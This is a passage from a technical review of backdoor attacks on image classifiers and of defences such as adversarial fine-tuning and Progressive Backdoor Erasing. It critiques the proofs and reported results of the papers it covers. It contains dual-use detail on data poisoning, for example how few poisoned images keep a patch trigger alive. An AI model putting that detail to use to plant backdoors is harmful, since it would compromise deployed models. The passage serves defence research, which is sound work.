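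$$F(W) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp\langle w_{y_i},x_i\rangle}{\sum_{j}\exp\langle w_j,x_i\rangle} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2 .$$

The last term penalises large weights. It removes any component of the weights that neither the clean images nor the trigger needs, so every weight vector splits into two parts:

$$w_j = w_j^{\parallel} + u_j P .$$

The first part lies in the subspace of clean images, and the second measures how much of the trigger an image contains. On a clean image the second part contributes nothing. On a triggered image it changes the score of class $j$ by $u_j|P|^2$. A lemma then says that the first part stays close to the weights $\widetilde W$ of a benign model, and that the trigger's weight for the target class has a minimum size:

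$$\|W^{\parallel}-\widetilde W\| \le \frac{\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt2\,\lambda}, \qquad u_t \ge \frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt2\,\lambda}.$$

For all other classes, $u_j$ is zero or negative. The model therefore behaves almost normally on clean images and responds strongly to the trigger.

The next step is the adversarial attack. Mu and colleagues look for one perturbation $r$, of length at most $\delta$, that raises the target class above its strongest competitor on average over all $N$ images from other classes:

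$$\max_{|r|\le\delta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i:\,y_i\ne t}\;\min_{j\ne t}\,\langle w_t-w_j,\;x_i+r\rangle .$$

They also assume that the benign model classifies every image correctly with a margin of at least $\tau$, and that $\delta$ is small. The strongest competitor is then always the true class, and the best $r$ points along the average of $w_t-w_{y_i}$. This average again has two parts, $\alpha P$ along the trigger and $v$ in the subspace of clean images. The share of the perturbation that lies along the trigger is

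$$\frac{|r_\perp|}{|r|} = \frac{\alpha|P|}{\sqrt{\alpha^2|P|^2+|v|^2}},$$

where $r_\perp$ is the projection of $r$ onto $P$. This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the trigger. Putting the lemma's limits into it gives the theorem:

$$\frac{|r_\perp|}{|r|} \ge \frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2\ell^2|P|^4+\big(\ell|P|^2+\sqrt2K/(e^{\tau}+K)\big)^2}} .$$

### What the bound gives

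If the margin $\tau$ is large, the term with $K$ vanishes and $\ell|P|^2$ cancels. The bound becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2+1}} \approx 0.383,$$

which allows an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given pattern, so 0.383 is far above chance. It is also well short of the conclusion that Mu and colleagues draw, that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger. At 0.383, less than 15% of the perturbation's squared length lies along the trigger.

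The constants need correcting too. The main paper has $\sqrt2K$ in the last term and the supplement has $2K$, though the supplement's own equations lead to $\sqrt2K$. Niu and colleagues repeat the version with $\sqrt2K$. More importantly, the final substitution loses a factor $|P|$, because the top of the fraction should contain $\alpha|P|$ and the printed formula uses only $\alpha$. With the factor restored, the large-margin limit is

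$$\frac{(\sqrt2-1)|P|}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2|P|^2+1}} .$$

The corrected bound is still 0.383 for $|P|=1$, but such a trigger has the same length as the image. Turning nine of the 1,024 pixels white in a plain grey picture at half brightness makes a change with about 0.094 times the picture's length. The bound then falls to 0.039, only about twice the chance value.

The proof of the lemma has a more serious fault. Mu and colleagues compare the trained weights with a simple candidate, the benign weights plus $\gamma P$ for the target class, where $\gamma=\ell|P|^2/\lambda$. They argue that the two have similar losses and therefore lie close together. For this kind of loss, a gap of $g$ between the two losses allows a distance of up to $\sqrt{2g/\lambda}$, but they use $\sqrt{g/\lambda}$. After restoring the missing factor of 2, the trained weights may lie as far as $\gamma$ from the candidate.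 The lower bound on $u_t$ is $\gamma$ minus that distance, so both it and the theorem's bound drop to zero.

The large-margin limit also conflicts with the model. At the minimum of $F$, the trigger's weight for the target class is exactly

$$u_t = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{\text{poisoned } i}\big(1-p_t(x_i+P)\big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the trained model gives the target class. Every term in the sum is positive, so the model does learn to associate the trigger with $t$. But the poisoned images show the target class anyway. A model with a large margin is almost certain about them without the trigger, and then every term is close to zero. The proof lets a large margin shrink the clean weights while the trigger's weight keeps its full size, although the margin shrinks both.

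The exact formula for the angle does not depend on these steps, and it gives a more useful bound if one starts from a backdoor that works. None of the papers makes the following argument. For a clean image of class $y$, let $M$ be the amount by which $y$ leads the target class, and split $w_t-w_y$ into $v+\alpha P$ as before. Adding the trigger raises the target by $\alpha|P|^2$ relative to $y$, so the trigger overcomes this lead only if $\alpha|P|^2>M$. An attack that could not use the trigger's direction would need a perturbation of length at least $D=M/|v|$ to do the same. Together these give

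$$\cos(r,P) > \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2+|P|^2}}$$

for the perturbation that most efficiently raises $t$ above $y$.

The cosine is above 0.89 if the trigger is half as long as the clean route $D$, and above 0.71 if the two are equally long. For a trigger ten times as long as the clean route, the lower bound is only 0.10. The attraction is therefore strong when the trigger is shorter than the clean route in the norm that limits the adversarial attack. A patch of nine pixels covers little of the image but can be long in the Euclidean norm, because it changes each of those pixels a lot.

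The linear model doesn't cover several cases in which Mu and colleagues observed the skew. A fixed pattern added to the image describes SIG well but can't represent WaNet or the input-aware attack. The model also can't represent all-to-all backdoors, because the trigger adds an amount to each class's score that can differ between classes but is the same for every image. To move class 1 to 2, class 2 to 3 and so on, with class 10 going back to 1, the amount would have to increase from each class to the next, yet also be larger for class 1 than for class 10, which is impossible.

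### From a targeted attack to an untargeted one

The main gap in the theorem is that it covers a different kind of attack from the one that produced the label counts. The proof optimises a single perturbation for all images and aims it at the target class, while the label counts came from untargeted attacks on one image at a time. Sharing one perturbation matters little in a linear model, since the best direction from class $y$ to $t$ is the same for every image of class $y$. The choice of target matters much more, because the proof assumes the attack is aimed at the target class and so can't explain why untargeted attacks lead there.

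A small calculation shows how an untargeted attack could come to favour the target class. The numbers are invented for illustration and come from none of the papers. In a linear model, a perturbation of Euclidean length $e$ can raise class $j$ relative to the true class $y$ by at most

$$e\,|w_j-w_y| .$$

Suppose that in the benign model this weight difference has length 1 for every wrong class. For the target class only, the backdoor adds a part of length 1 along the trigger, orthogonal to the original difference. The target's weight difference then has length $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.414$. With $e=0.5$, the attack can raise the target class by up to 0.707 and any other class by up to 0.5.

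On one frog picture, the network scores "frog" 0.6 above "airplane", the target class, and 0.5 above "deer". Without the backdoor, the attack could only bring "deer" level with "frog", and "airplane" would remain 0.1 behind. With the backdoor, the attack can put "airplane" 0.107 ahead of "frog", so the best untargeted perturbation now leads to the target class. On a second picture, "frog" is again 0.6 above "airplane" but only 0.3 above "cat". The attack can put "cat" 0.2 ahead of "frog", more than the 0.107 for "airplane", so the network classifies the adversarial example as "cat" despite the backdoor.

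The model generally assigns the adversarial example to the target class unless another class started out more than 0.207 closer. That biases the labels towards the target but leaves many examples in other classes, consistent with the label counts. The target's advantage grows with the size limit, to 0.414 at $e=1$, and shrinks if the model has learned the trigger only weakly. More classes should weaken the bias, since one of them is more likely to be close already. This agrees with most of the transformer results on CIFAR-100, but not with the strong skew for the BPP attack.

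The size of the trigger's change to each pixel matters when the attack limits the change per pixel, as PGD usually does. Suppose the trigger changes each of its pixels by $c$ brightness levels and the attack may change each pixel by up to 8. In a linear model, the attack can then reproduce a fraction $8/c$ of the trigger's effect, or all of it if $c$ is 8 or less. The fraction is one sixteenth for a patch that changes its pixels by 128 levels, and about a third or more for the faint trapdoor squares of Shan and colleagues, which change pixels by at most about 25 levels. These fractions roughly quantify the reason Karayalçin and colleagues gave for the difference between BadNets and WaNet.

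The calculation also assumes that the attack compares all wrong classes and picks the best one. PGD does not do this. In a linear model its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j\ne y} p_j\,(w_j-w_y),$$

so each wrong class pulls the image towards itself in proportion to its current probability $p_j$. If the score of "cat" is 3 points above that of "airplane", its probability is about 20 times as high ($e^3\approx20$) and it dominates the first steps. Each step towards "cat" makes "cat" more probable still. The attack can therefore settle on a nearby class and never use the backdoor, even when a perturbation of the same size would have reached the target class with more to spare.

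The linear argument could explain why, in the results of Abad and colleagues, untargeted PGD almost never reached the target class but targeted PGD reached it on nearly every image for BadNets and WaNet. The argument is only suggestive, because a deep network's gradients change as PGD perturbs the image.

### Backdoor neurons

For deep networks, Mu and colleagues offer only speculation about backdoor neurons, which Niu and colleagues repeat. An adversarial attack computes how the loss depends on each pixel, and this dependence runs through the neurons. A neuron has a large influence on the attack if small pixel changes affect it strongly and it affects the output strongly. Backdoor neurons should have a strong effect on the output, because the attacker trained the model to let a small pattern override everything else in the picture. In the linear model, the term $u_tP$ is analogous to such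 a neuron.

This explanation works only if the backdoor neurons are at least slightly active on ordinary images, or become active after the first few steps of the attack. The networks in these experiments use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and pass no gradient back in that state. If a backdoor neuron were inactive on clean images, an attack starting from a clean image would initially get no gradient through it.

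The pruning results of Mu and colleagues fit this requirement. Fine-pruning, an older defence, deletes the neurons that are least active on clean images. On CIFAR-10 it left ASRs of 66% to 99%, which suggests that the backdoor did not depend mainly on silent neurons. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which finds the neurons to delete by perturbing the model's weights, cut the ASR to below 2% for all five attacks and kept accuracy above 92%. The backdoor can evidently be concentrated enough for pruning to remove it, but this doesn't show that adversarial examples use the same neurons.

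A direct test would be to delete those neurons and compute new adversarial examples on the pruned model. If the explanation is right, the excess in the target class should disappear along with the backdoor, and deleting an equal number of other neurons should not remove the excess.

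## Fine-tuning on adversarial examples with a small clean set

A defender can train on adversarial examples even if nobody is sure why they resemble triggered images. The basic method perturbs each clean image to fool the backdoored model, then retrains the model to give the perturbed image its correct label. *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense* (Mu, Wang and Niu, 2022), an early manuscript of the work that became *Progressive Backdoor Erasing*, proposed this method. Niu and colleagues kept the name adversarial fine-tuning in their 2024 paper.

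### One image through both steps

The defender has $m$ clean images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. An untargeted attack on the backdoored model, whose weights are $\theta'$, turns each image into an adversarial example $\tilde{x}_i'$. The first round of training starts from $\theta'$ and solves

$$\min_\theta\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(\tilde{x}_i';\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The second round is ordinary fine-tuning on the unperturbed images.

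Take a frog picture and a backdoor with the target class "airplane", using invented numbers. The backdoored model gives the clean picture a 99% probability of being a frog. After the attack it gives "airplane" 90%, "frog" 5% and all other classes together 5%. The defender puts the perturbed picture in the training set with the label "frog". How strongly training then pushes on the score $z_j$ of each class depends on

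$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ and the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The result is 0.90 for "airplane" and −0.95 for "frog", so a training step lowers the first score and raises the second. If the perturbation activated the neurons that respond to the trigger, those neurons lose some of their influence on "airplane".

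The correct labels break the link between the trigger and "airplane" because they come from all ten classes. In the attacker's training data, the trigger always appeared with the label "airplane". In the defender's data, perturbations with a similar effect appear with that label only about a tenth of the time, so they no longer help the network predict any particular class.

The linear model from the previous section shows how this differs from plain fine-tuning, although Mu and colleagues do not use it for that purpose. There, $u_j$ is the weight that class $j$ gives to the trigger pattern $P$. One training step on the image $x+r$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes this weight to

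$$u_j - \eta\,\big(p_j-\mathbf{1}[j=y]\big)\,\frac{\langle r,P\rangle}{|P|^2}.$$

For a clean image $r$ is zero, so plain fine-tuning doesn't change the trigger's weights, except that the penalty on large weights slowly shrinks them. If the perturbation of the frog picture points partly along the trigger, the step lowers the trigger's weight for "airplane" and raises it for "frog". Both changes make it harder for the trigger to make the model label a frog "airplane". The second change occurs even if the model labels the adversarial example "deer", which could help explain how the method works when the model assigns more than half of the adversarial examples to classes other than the target.

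The attack limits the size of the perturbation but, contrary to common practice, lets pixel values leave the valid range, which Mu and colleagues say improves the defence. The results don't have to be displayable images because the defender feeds the numbers directly to the network. The algorithm also computes all the adversarial examples once, before retraining begins, whereas standard adversarial training, which aims to make a model robust to adversarial attacks, keeps computing new ones as the model changes.

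The second round repairs the loss of accuracy from the first. In the 2022 manuscript, it raised average accuracy across the five attacks on CIFAR-10 from 83.89% to 86.70%, while the average ASR rose slightly, from 2.11% to 2.40%. The benefit varied by attack. Accuracy for the SIG model rose from 76.04% to 82.34%, but the WaNet model gained only 0.03 points and its ASR rose from 0.75% to 1.46%. Mu and colleagues call this round optional, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger can measure only the gain in accuracy, not the rise in ASR.

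### No pattern to reconstruct

On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse must run 43 trigger searches, one per class, before unlearning can start. Adversarial fine-tuning runs one attack per image and does not estimate the target class.

It also doesn't rely on Neural Cleanse's assumption that one pattern works on all images. It needs perturbations that affect the model as the trigger does, but these can differ completely from one image to the next, so input-dependent triggers pose no special problem. All-to-all backdoors don't either, because the frog picture gets the label "frog" whichever class the attacker assigned to frogs.

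When its assumption holds, Neural Cleanse has an advantage over an untargeted attack. It finds a pattern that reliably activates the backdoor, so the training images made with that pattern all target the backdoor. In an untargeted attack, much of the perturbation may exploit unrelated weaknesses of the model.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Niu and colleagues tested adversarial fine-tuning with the usual 5% clean set and 10% poisoning. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets from 100% to 1.09% and lowered accuracy from 94.67% to 94.20%. For WaNet, the ASR fell from 99.50% to 0.46% and accuracy rose slightly to 94.32%.

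The table compares the method with Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and I-BAU, two other methods that don't reconstruct a fixed pattern. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced I-BAU, which also retrains the model against perturbations computed from clean images. Each cell gives ACC / ASR in percent.

| Attack | Adversarial fine-tuning | ANP | I-BAU |
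|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.20 / 1.09 | 93.39 / 1.66 | 88.61 / 9.08 |
| Blend | 93.98 / 0.93 | 92.03 / 1.81 | 90.14 / 16.59 |
| SIG | 93.35 / 1.39 | 92.48 / 1.27 | 89.15 / 4.45 |
| Input-aware | 93.01 / 1.12 | 93.42 / 1.36 | 87.09 / 2.04 |
| WaNet | 94.32 / 0.46 | 93.36 / 0.62 | 90.06 / 7.17 |

Niu and colleagues write that their method clearly beats every other defence except Neural Cleanse against BadNets, but their results include two more exceptions. Neural Cleanse also reached a lower ASR against Blend (0.63% compared with 0.93%), and ANP did slightly better against SIG.

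Differences this small mean little. The CIFAR-10 test set has 9,000 images outside the target class, so 0.63% and 0.93% correspond to about 57 and 84 images. A benign model with 94% accuracy would misclassify about 0.7% of them as the target class if its errors were spread evenly across classes. The best results are close to that rate, and the tables don't report variation across repeated runs. The advantage over ANP is therefore modest, about 0.3 points of ASR and 0.8 points of accuracy on average.

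The advantage over plain fine-tuning looks much larger, but the two runs probably used different learning rates or training lengths. Plain fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the BadNets model from 94.67% to 85.82%. Adversarial fine-tuning also ends with plain fine-tuning on the same kind of clean set, yet that model finished at 94.20%. If the settings did differ, gentler ones might have given plain fine-tuning a better accuracy too, and the table doesn't show what its ASR would then have been.

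### Traffic signs, larger images and all-to-all backdoors

On the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, adversarial fine-tuning again brought every ASR below 2%, but it reduced accuracy more. The table gives ACC / ASR in percent.

| Attack | Before defence | Adversarial fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | I-BAU | ANP | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.02 / 100.00 | 94.43 / 0.47 | 95.01 / 8.32 | 99.32 / 1.17 | 95.13 / 1.35 | 96.78 / 0.12 |
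| Blend | 99.39 / 99.92 | 94.57 / 1.72 | 90.68 / 40.12 | 97.38 / 4.42 | 94.02 / 2.68 | 96.48 / 5.81 |
| SIG | 98.56 / 95.81 | 94.05 / 1.78 | 91.63 / 36.30 | 97.89 / 4.65 | 93.32 / 3.65 | 93.40 / 1.32 |
| Input-aware | 99.27 / 99.84 | 96.68 / 0.99 | 97.10 / 16.33 | 97.53 / 0.06 | 95.88 / 1.68 | no effect |
| WaNet | 98.97 / 98.78 | 96.56 / 0.47 | 96.70 / 4.20 | 97.40 / 0.49 | 96.47 / 0.94 | no effect |

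For BadNets, the model's error rate on ordinary signs rose from about 1% to 5.6%. I-BAU kept accuracy higher in all five cases and had a far lower ASR against the input-aware attack. Its ASR was worse for Blend and SIG, at more than 4% for each, but a defender who values accuracy on ordinary signs could reasonably prefer it here.

Niu and colleagues also tested on ten classes of ImageNet, where plain fine-tuning left attack success rates (ASR) of 95.84% for BadNets and 63.56% for SIG. Adversarial fine-tuning cut these to 1.69% and 0.70%. It brought all five attacks below 2%, with accuracy losses of 1.5 to 4.6 points. Neural Cleanse reached a lower ASR for BadNets, 0.75%, but accuracy dropped from 97.37% to 81.63%. Neural Attention Distillation, which trains the model to imitate the activations of a fine-tuned copy, did better against the two attacks that vary with the image. Its ASR was 0.14%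 for the input-aware attack and 0.40% for WaNet, compared with 0.91% and 0.48% for adversarial fine-tuning.

Tiny-ImageNet is a useful test because it has 200 classes, and the skew towards the target class, from which the method starts, was unreliable in some models with many classes. In the 2022 manuscript, adversarial fine-tuning cut the ASR from 99.89% to 1.65% for BadNets, from 99.74% to 1.19% for SIG and from 97.30% to 4.19% for Blend. Accuracy fell by 5.2 to 5.5 points from about 68%. The BadNets result is impressive because plain fine-tuning had left a BadNets model on this data set with an ASR of 99.26%. For Blend, plain fine-tuning had reached a lower ASR of 1.02%, although on a different backdoored model.

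The all-to-all results on CIFAR-10 support the claim that the defender doesn't need to know the target. Neural Cleanse left the ASRs of all five backdoors unchanged, while adversarial fine-tuning reduced them to between 0.62% and 1.01% and kept accuracy above 93%. ANP again did almost as well, and did slightly better on SIG, with an ASR of 0.87%. Plain fine-tuning cut the ASRs to between 3% and 8%, so these backdoors seem easier to remove than some of the all-to-one backdoors.

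### Settings chosen for each attack

Mu and colleagues knew which attack they were defending against when they produced the reported results. In the 2022 manuscript, they write that they "adaptively" set the perturbation parameters to different values for each backdoor. Their supplement to the later paper doesn't list these values. A defender can't choose settings this way without knowing whether the suspect model contains a BadNets patch, a warp or no backdoor at all.

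The choice of size limit matters because a strong perturbation can reproduce more of the trigger's effect but, as Mu and colleagues note, also lowers accuracy in the first round. The defender can measure accuracy on held-out clean images but can't measure the ASR, so tuning for accuracy would lead to weak perturbations that may leave the backdoor in place. A fair test would fix one setting in advance and use it for every attack. A defender could plant a known backdoor in a similar model and tune the method on that, though the settings might not suit a different trigger.

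The two versions of the work also report different results for adversarial fine-tuning on the CIFAR-10 model with the WaNet backdoor. The ASR after adversarial fine-tuning is 1.46% in the manuscript and 0.46% in the 2024 paper, although the starting values and the result for plain fine-tuning are the same in both. The most likely explanation is a new run of adversarial fine-tuning with better settings.

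Some GTSRB figures are harder to explain. For the input-aware attack, both versions report 96.68% accuracy for adversarial fine-tuning, but the ASR is 2.99% in one and 0.99% in the other. The accuracy of plain fine-tuning drops from 99.10% to 97.10% between the versions, while its ASR stays at 16.33%. In each pair, only one number changes, and by exactly two points, which looks more like a copying error than a new experiment. If 2.99% is correct, ANP also did better than adversarial fine-tuning here.

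Even so, the large reductions are unlikely to be spurious, since they appear for five attacks and several data sets. But the experiments come from overlapping groups of authors, and comparisons by others show that a defence's score can depend heavily on the setup. In tests by Niu and colleagues, ANP reduced the ASR of Blend on CIFAR-10 to 1.81%. In *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024), ANP reduced it only to 8.63%, and accuracy fell by 4.46 points. That paper also tests I-BAU, but not adversarial fine-tuning.

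The size of the clean set matters too. Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU still works with only 100 clean images, when all the other defences they tested failed. The CIFAR-10 results above for adversarial fine-tuning used 2,500 clean images.

### Does the resemblance to the trigger matter?

In the experiments, fine-tuning on adversarial examples removed the measured effect of many backdoors. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the examples' resemblance to triggered images, but at least two other explanations are possible. Training on perturbed images may make a model less sensitive to all small patterns, including triggers. Or the retraining may move the weights further from their starting point than plain fine-tuning does.

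The second possibility has some independent support. *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023) reports that plain fine-tuning failed against Blend on CIFAR-10, with 10% poisoning and a 5% clean set. The paper suggests this happened because the model already fits the clean images so well that training barely changes the weights. In the frog example, the push on the "frog" score is only $1-0.99=0.01$ for the clean picture, but 0.95 for the adversarial example. Any images the model gets badly wrong would produce large updates, whether or not they resemble the trigger.

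*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tested plain fine-tuning with all the available clean samples, to rule out a shortage of data, and the model still often stayed in what the paper calls a "backdoor region". Moving the weights further from their starting values lowered the attack success rate and had little effect on the loss for clean images. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that a modified form of fine-tuning removed backdoors in cases where the conventional form did not always work, and that it outperformed other leading defences. Plain fine-tuning with one set of parameters is therefore a weak baseline.

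The feature distances in the 2022 manuscript give another reason to doubt the proposed explanation. For BadNets, adversarial examples made with the benign model were 102.58 from the triggered images, and those made with the backdoored model were 85.11 away. The distance fell by only 17%, compared with about 40% for Blend and 42% for SIG on the same network. If resemblance to the triggered images determined the outcome, BadNets should have been the hardest of the three to remove, but it ended with the lowest ASR, at 2.37%, compared with 3.88% for Blend and 2.67% for SIG. These are only three cases, with separately tuned perturbations, so they can't settle the question.

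Neither Mu and colleagues nor Niu and colleagues include a control that would separate these possibilities. The simplest one would fine-tune the backdoored model on adversarial examples computed on a clean model. If the ASR fell just as far, the examples would not need to resemble the trigger. If it fell less, the result would be ambiguous, because examples from a clean model may rarely fool the backdoored one, and fine-tuning on them would then produce only small updates whether or not resemblance to the trigger matters. In the trapdoor experiments, at most 3% of the adversarial examples from the clean model succeeded on the trapdoored one.

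A better control would make all the examples on the backdoored model, using targeted attacks. An experimenter who knows the backdoor's target class could aim one set of examples at that class and another at other wrong classes, and match the two sets for perturbation size and training loss. The difference in ASR after fine-tuning would show how much aiming at the target class helps remove the backdoor.

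Work from other groups supports parts of the underlying connection but does not test this point. *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, presented in 2025, reports that images carrying a trigger are harder to turn into adversarial examples, and that successful attacks on them tend to restore the true label. This agrees with what Karayalçin and colleagues saw in vision transformers. However, these attacks start from triggered images, while adversarial fine-tuning with a clean set starts from images without the trigger.

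## Progressive erasing when the available data are partly poisoned

Adversarial fine-tuning needs correctly labelled images, which a defender can't count on if the only images available come from the poisoned training data. Mu and colleagues therefore put the method into a loop, which they call Progressive Backdoor Erasing (PBE). The defender repairs the model a little with the available data, uses the repaired model to pick out cleaner data, and then repairs the model again with that data. In 2024 Niu and colleagues extended PBE into Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), which works with a much smaller set of images.

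### The loop

PBE assumes that the defender has the backdoored model, with weights $\theta'$, and all the labelled training data, but doesn't know which images the attacker altered. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, that means 50,000 images, of which 5,000 are poisoned. The defender then works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the training data. About one image in ten will be poisoned.
2. Fine-tune the model on adversarial examples of the sample, then on the sample itself. This gives new weights $\theta^t$.
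3. Run every training image through both the original backdoored model and the repaired one, and rank the images by how well the two outputs agree.
4. Take the top of the ranking as the new sample and return to step 2.

Agreement is the cosine similarity between the two models' logits, the class scores before the softmax step:

$$S(x) = \frac{\langle a(x;\theta'),\,a(x;\theta^t)\rangle}{|a(x;\theta')|\;|a(x;\theta^t)|}.$$

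Mu and colleagues keep only the top 10% or 20% of the ranking in the first rounds and 70% in later ones. Both cuts leave room for error. Of the 50,000 training images, 45,000 are clean and 5,000 are poisoned. The early cut keeps at most 10,000 images. The later cut discards 15,000, enough to remove every poisoned image along with 10,000 clean ones. This margin depends on the poisoning rate. If half the training data were poisoned, keeping 70% would include at least 10,000 poisoned images.

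### Starting from a poisoned sample

The first round can weaken the backdoor even though a tenth of the sample trains the model to keep it. The linear model from the earlier sections suggests why. In that model, $u_t$ is the target class's weight on the trigger.

In an example with invented numbers, the data contain nine clean images from other classes and one poisoned image. Each clean image's perturbation contains 0.3 of the trigger, and the model gives the perturbed images an average probability of 40% for the target class. Training with the correct labels then lowers the trigger's weight $u_t$ by $9 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 1.08$, in units of the learning rate. The attack on the poisoned image is meant to move it out of the target class, so it removes part of the trigger. If 0.7 of the trigger remains and the target class has a probability of 50%, training with the false label raises $u_t$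 by $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$, so the weight falls by 0.73 overall.

The second half of the fine-tuning has no such protection. It uses unperturbed images. The clean ones do not contain the trigger, so only the poisoned ones affect $u_t$, and they raise it. Cleaning the sample is therefore most important for this half. Mu and colleagues do not separate the two effects, but their plots show the ASR dropping quickly in the first rounds, while the later rounds mainly restore accuracy.

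### Sorting images with a half-purified model

The repaired model can be used for sorting as long as it responds less strongly to the trigger than the original did, even if some of the backdoor remains. Suppose there are three classes, "airplane" (the target), "frog" and "deer", with the following logits, which are again invented.

| Image | Backdoored model | Half-purified model | Cosine similarity |
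|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | 0, 10, 1 | 1, 7, 2 | 0.97 |
| Frog with trigger | 10, 1, 0 | 6, 5, 1 | 0.82 |

The half-purified model still classifies the triggered frog as an airplane, so comparing only the predicted labels would show no change. But the score for "frog" has risen from 1 to 5, which is enough to rank the image below the clean one. The next sample therefore contains fewer poisoned images, so the next repair removes more of the backdoor and widens the gap between clean and poisoned images.

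Niu and colleagues report that the ranking caught 473 of 500 SIG images, which this reasoning does not explain. SIG's poisoned images really are airplanes, so a benign model and a backdoored one should both classify them as airplanes. The stripes may change the logits enough to lower the cosine even when the label stays the same. It is also unclear how these images were chosen. Another of their experiments has 5,000 SIG images, as many as CIFAR-10 has training images in any one class. If the attacker had altered only the target class, the model would have been trained on no unstriped example of it, and an accuracy of 94.15% on ordinary images would be very surprising. The attacker in that experiment probably altered images from other classes too, which would make the poisoned images easier to find.

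### Results without a clean set

Mu and colleagues compared PBE on poisoned training data with the same fine-tuning on a clean set. Each cell gives ACC / ASR in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no clean set | CIFAR-10, clean set | GTSRB, no clean set | GTSRB, clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.02 / 11.30 | 94.20 / 1.09 | 90.13 / 12.31 | 94.43 / 0.47 |
| Blend | 93.04 / 1.16 | 93.98 / 0.93 | 90.10 / 8.74 | 94.57 / 1.72 |
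| SIG | 93.56 / 1.76 | 93.35 / 1.39 | 90.31 / 7.59 | 94.05 / 1.78 |
| Input-aware | 93.01 / 1.12 | 93.01 / 1.12 | 96.68 / 0.99 | 96.68 / 0.99 |
| WaNet | 93.67 / 0.86 | 94.32 / 0.46 | 91.23 / 3.63 | 96.56 / 0.47 |

On CIFAR-10, the lack of a clean set barely affects the results except against BadNets, where one triggered image in nine is still classified as the target class. The results are considerably worse on traffic signs, where the ASR stays above 7% for all three attacks with fixed triggers. Accuracy for these models drops from about 99% to about 90%, so the repaired models misclassify roughly ten times as many ordinary signs as before. On Tiny-ImageNet, the four attacks tested have ASRs between 4.23% and 8.25% after the repair.

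### Why a few missed patches keep the backdoor alive

Mu and colleagues attribute the BadNets result to missed poisoned images, since a visible patch can plant a backdoor with very few examples. Two independent experiments show roughly how few. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 models with a single coloured pixel as the trigger. The ASR was 94% with 500 poisoned images, 89% with 250 and 63% with 125, and the attack stopped working at around 64. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found that four of six attacks reached an ASR of nearly 100% with 0.5% of the training data poisoned, which is 250 images.

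Those models learned the trigger from scratch, whereas PBE starts from a model that already responds to it, which gives missed images an outsized influence. As in the earlier frog example, a clean picture pushes on the class scores with a strength of about 0.01. A missed frog labelled "airplane" pushes with a strength of almost 1 once the model has started to classify it as a frog. Sixty such images push about as hard as 6,000 clean ones, and they all push in the same direction because they share the same patch and label.

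The data must account for most of the difference, because the same fine-tuning reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.09% when the data were clean. This is evidence against the alternative explanation, that adversarial examples are bad substitutes for a patch because small perturbations imitate it poorly. The all-to-all results also fit, since PBE reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.68% without a clean set. In an all-to-all attack, the missed images are divided among ten pairs of source and target classes, so each pair gets only a few.

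The poor GTSRB results for Blend and SIG show that the problem isn't confined to visible patches.

Filtering alone would not have been enough either. Li and colleagues set aside the 20% of the CIFAR-10 images that looked most suspicious and fine-tuned all layers of a BadNets model on the rest, but the ASR stayed at 99.12%. A new model trained on the same remaining images had an ASR of 11.21%. When they set aside only 1%, which left about nine-tenths of the poisoned images, even a new model had an ASR of 100%. An existing backdoor evidently survives ordinary fine-tuning on mostly clean data, so PBE needs the adversarial examples to remove it.

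### The input-aware attack's duplicate figures

In the table above, the results for the input-aware attack with and without a clean set are identical to the second decimal on both data sets. They are also identical in the all-to-all experiment (93.28 / 0.75). This can't be a coincidence, because the two settings use different numbers of images, so the results of two separate runs would differ at least slightly even if all the images were clean.

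Mu and colleagues most likely did only one run, because the input-aware attack leaves no fixed set of poisoned images for a defender to sample, whereas BadNets does. In the input-aware attack, the attacker controls the training and trains the trigger generator together with the classifier, so the triggers change as training goes on. Li and colleagues had the same problem and had to make a poisoned data set by using the attack's trained generator to poison ordinary training data. If Mu and colleagues did not do this, their "poisoned" sample for this attack was clean, and they reported the clean-set result twice.

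WaNet weakens this explanation slightly, because its original attacker also controls the training but its figures differ between the two settings. In any case, the input-aware figures from 2022 are not evidence that PBE can handle partly poisoned data. In Li and colleagues' version, which has real poisoned images, the input-aware attack was among the hardest to remove, and their own defence left an ASR of 18.46% on CIFAR-10.

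### What the average precision counts

Mu and colleagues measure the quality of the sorting with average precision (AP). They compute it by going down the ranking, recording at each positive image the share of images so far that are positive, and averaging these shares. For the Blend attack on CIFAR-10, AP rises from 0.25 in the first rounds to 0.93 in the last. AP depends heavily on which images count as positive.

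The paper describes a ranking with clean images at the top, which suggests that clean images are the positives. But then 0.25 is impossible. The worst conceivable ranking puts all 5,000 poisoned images first and the 45,000 clean ones after them, and its AP is

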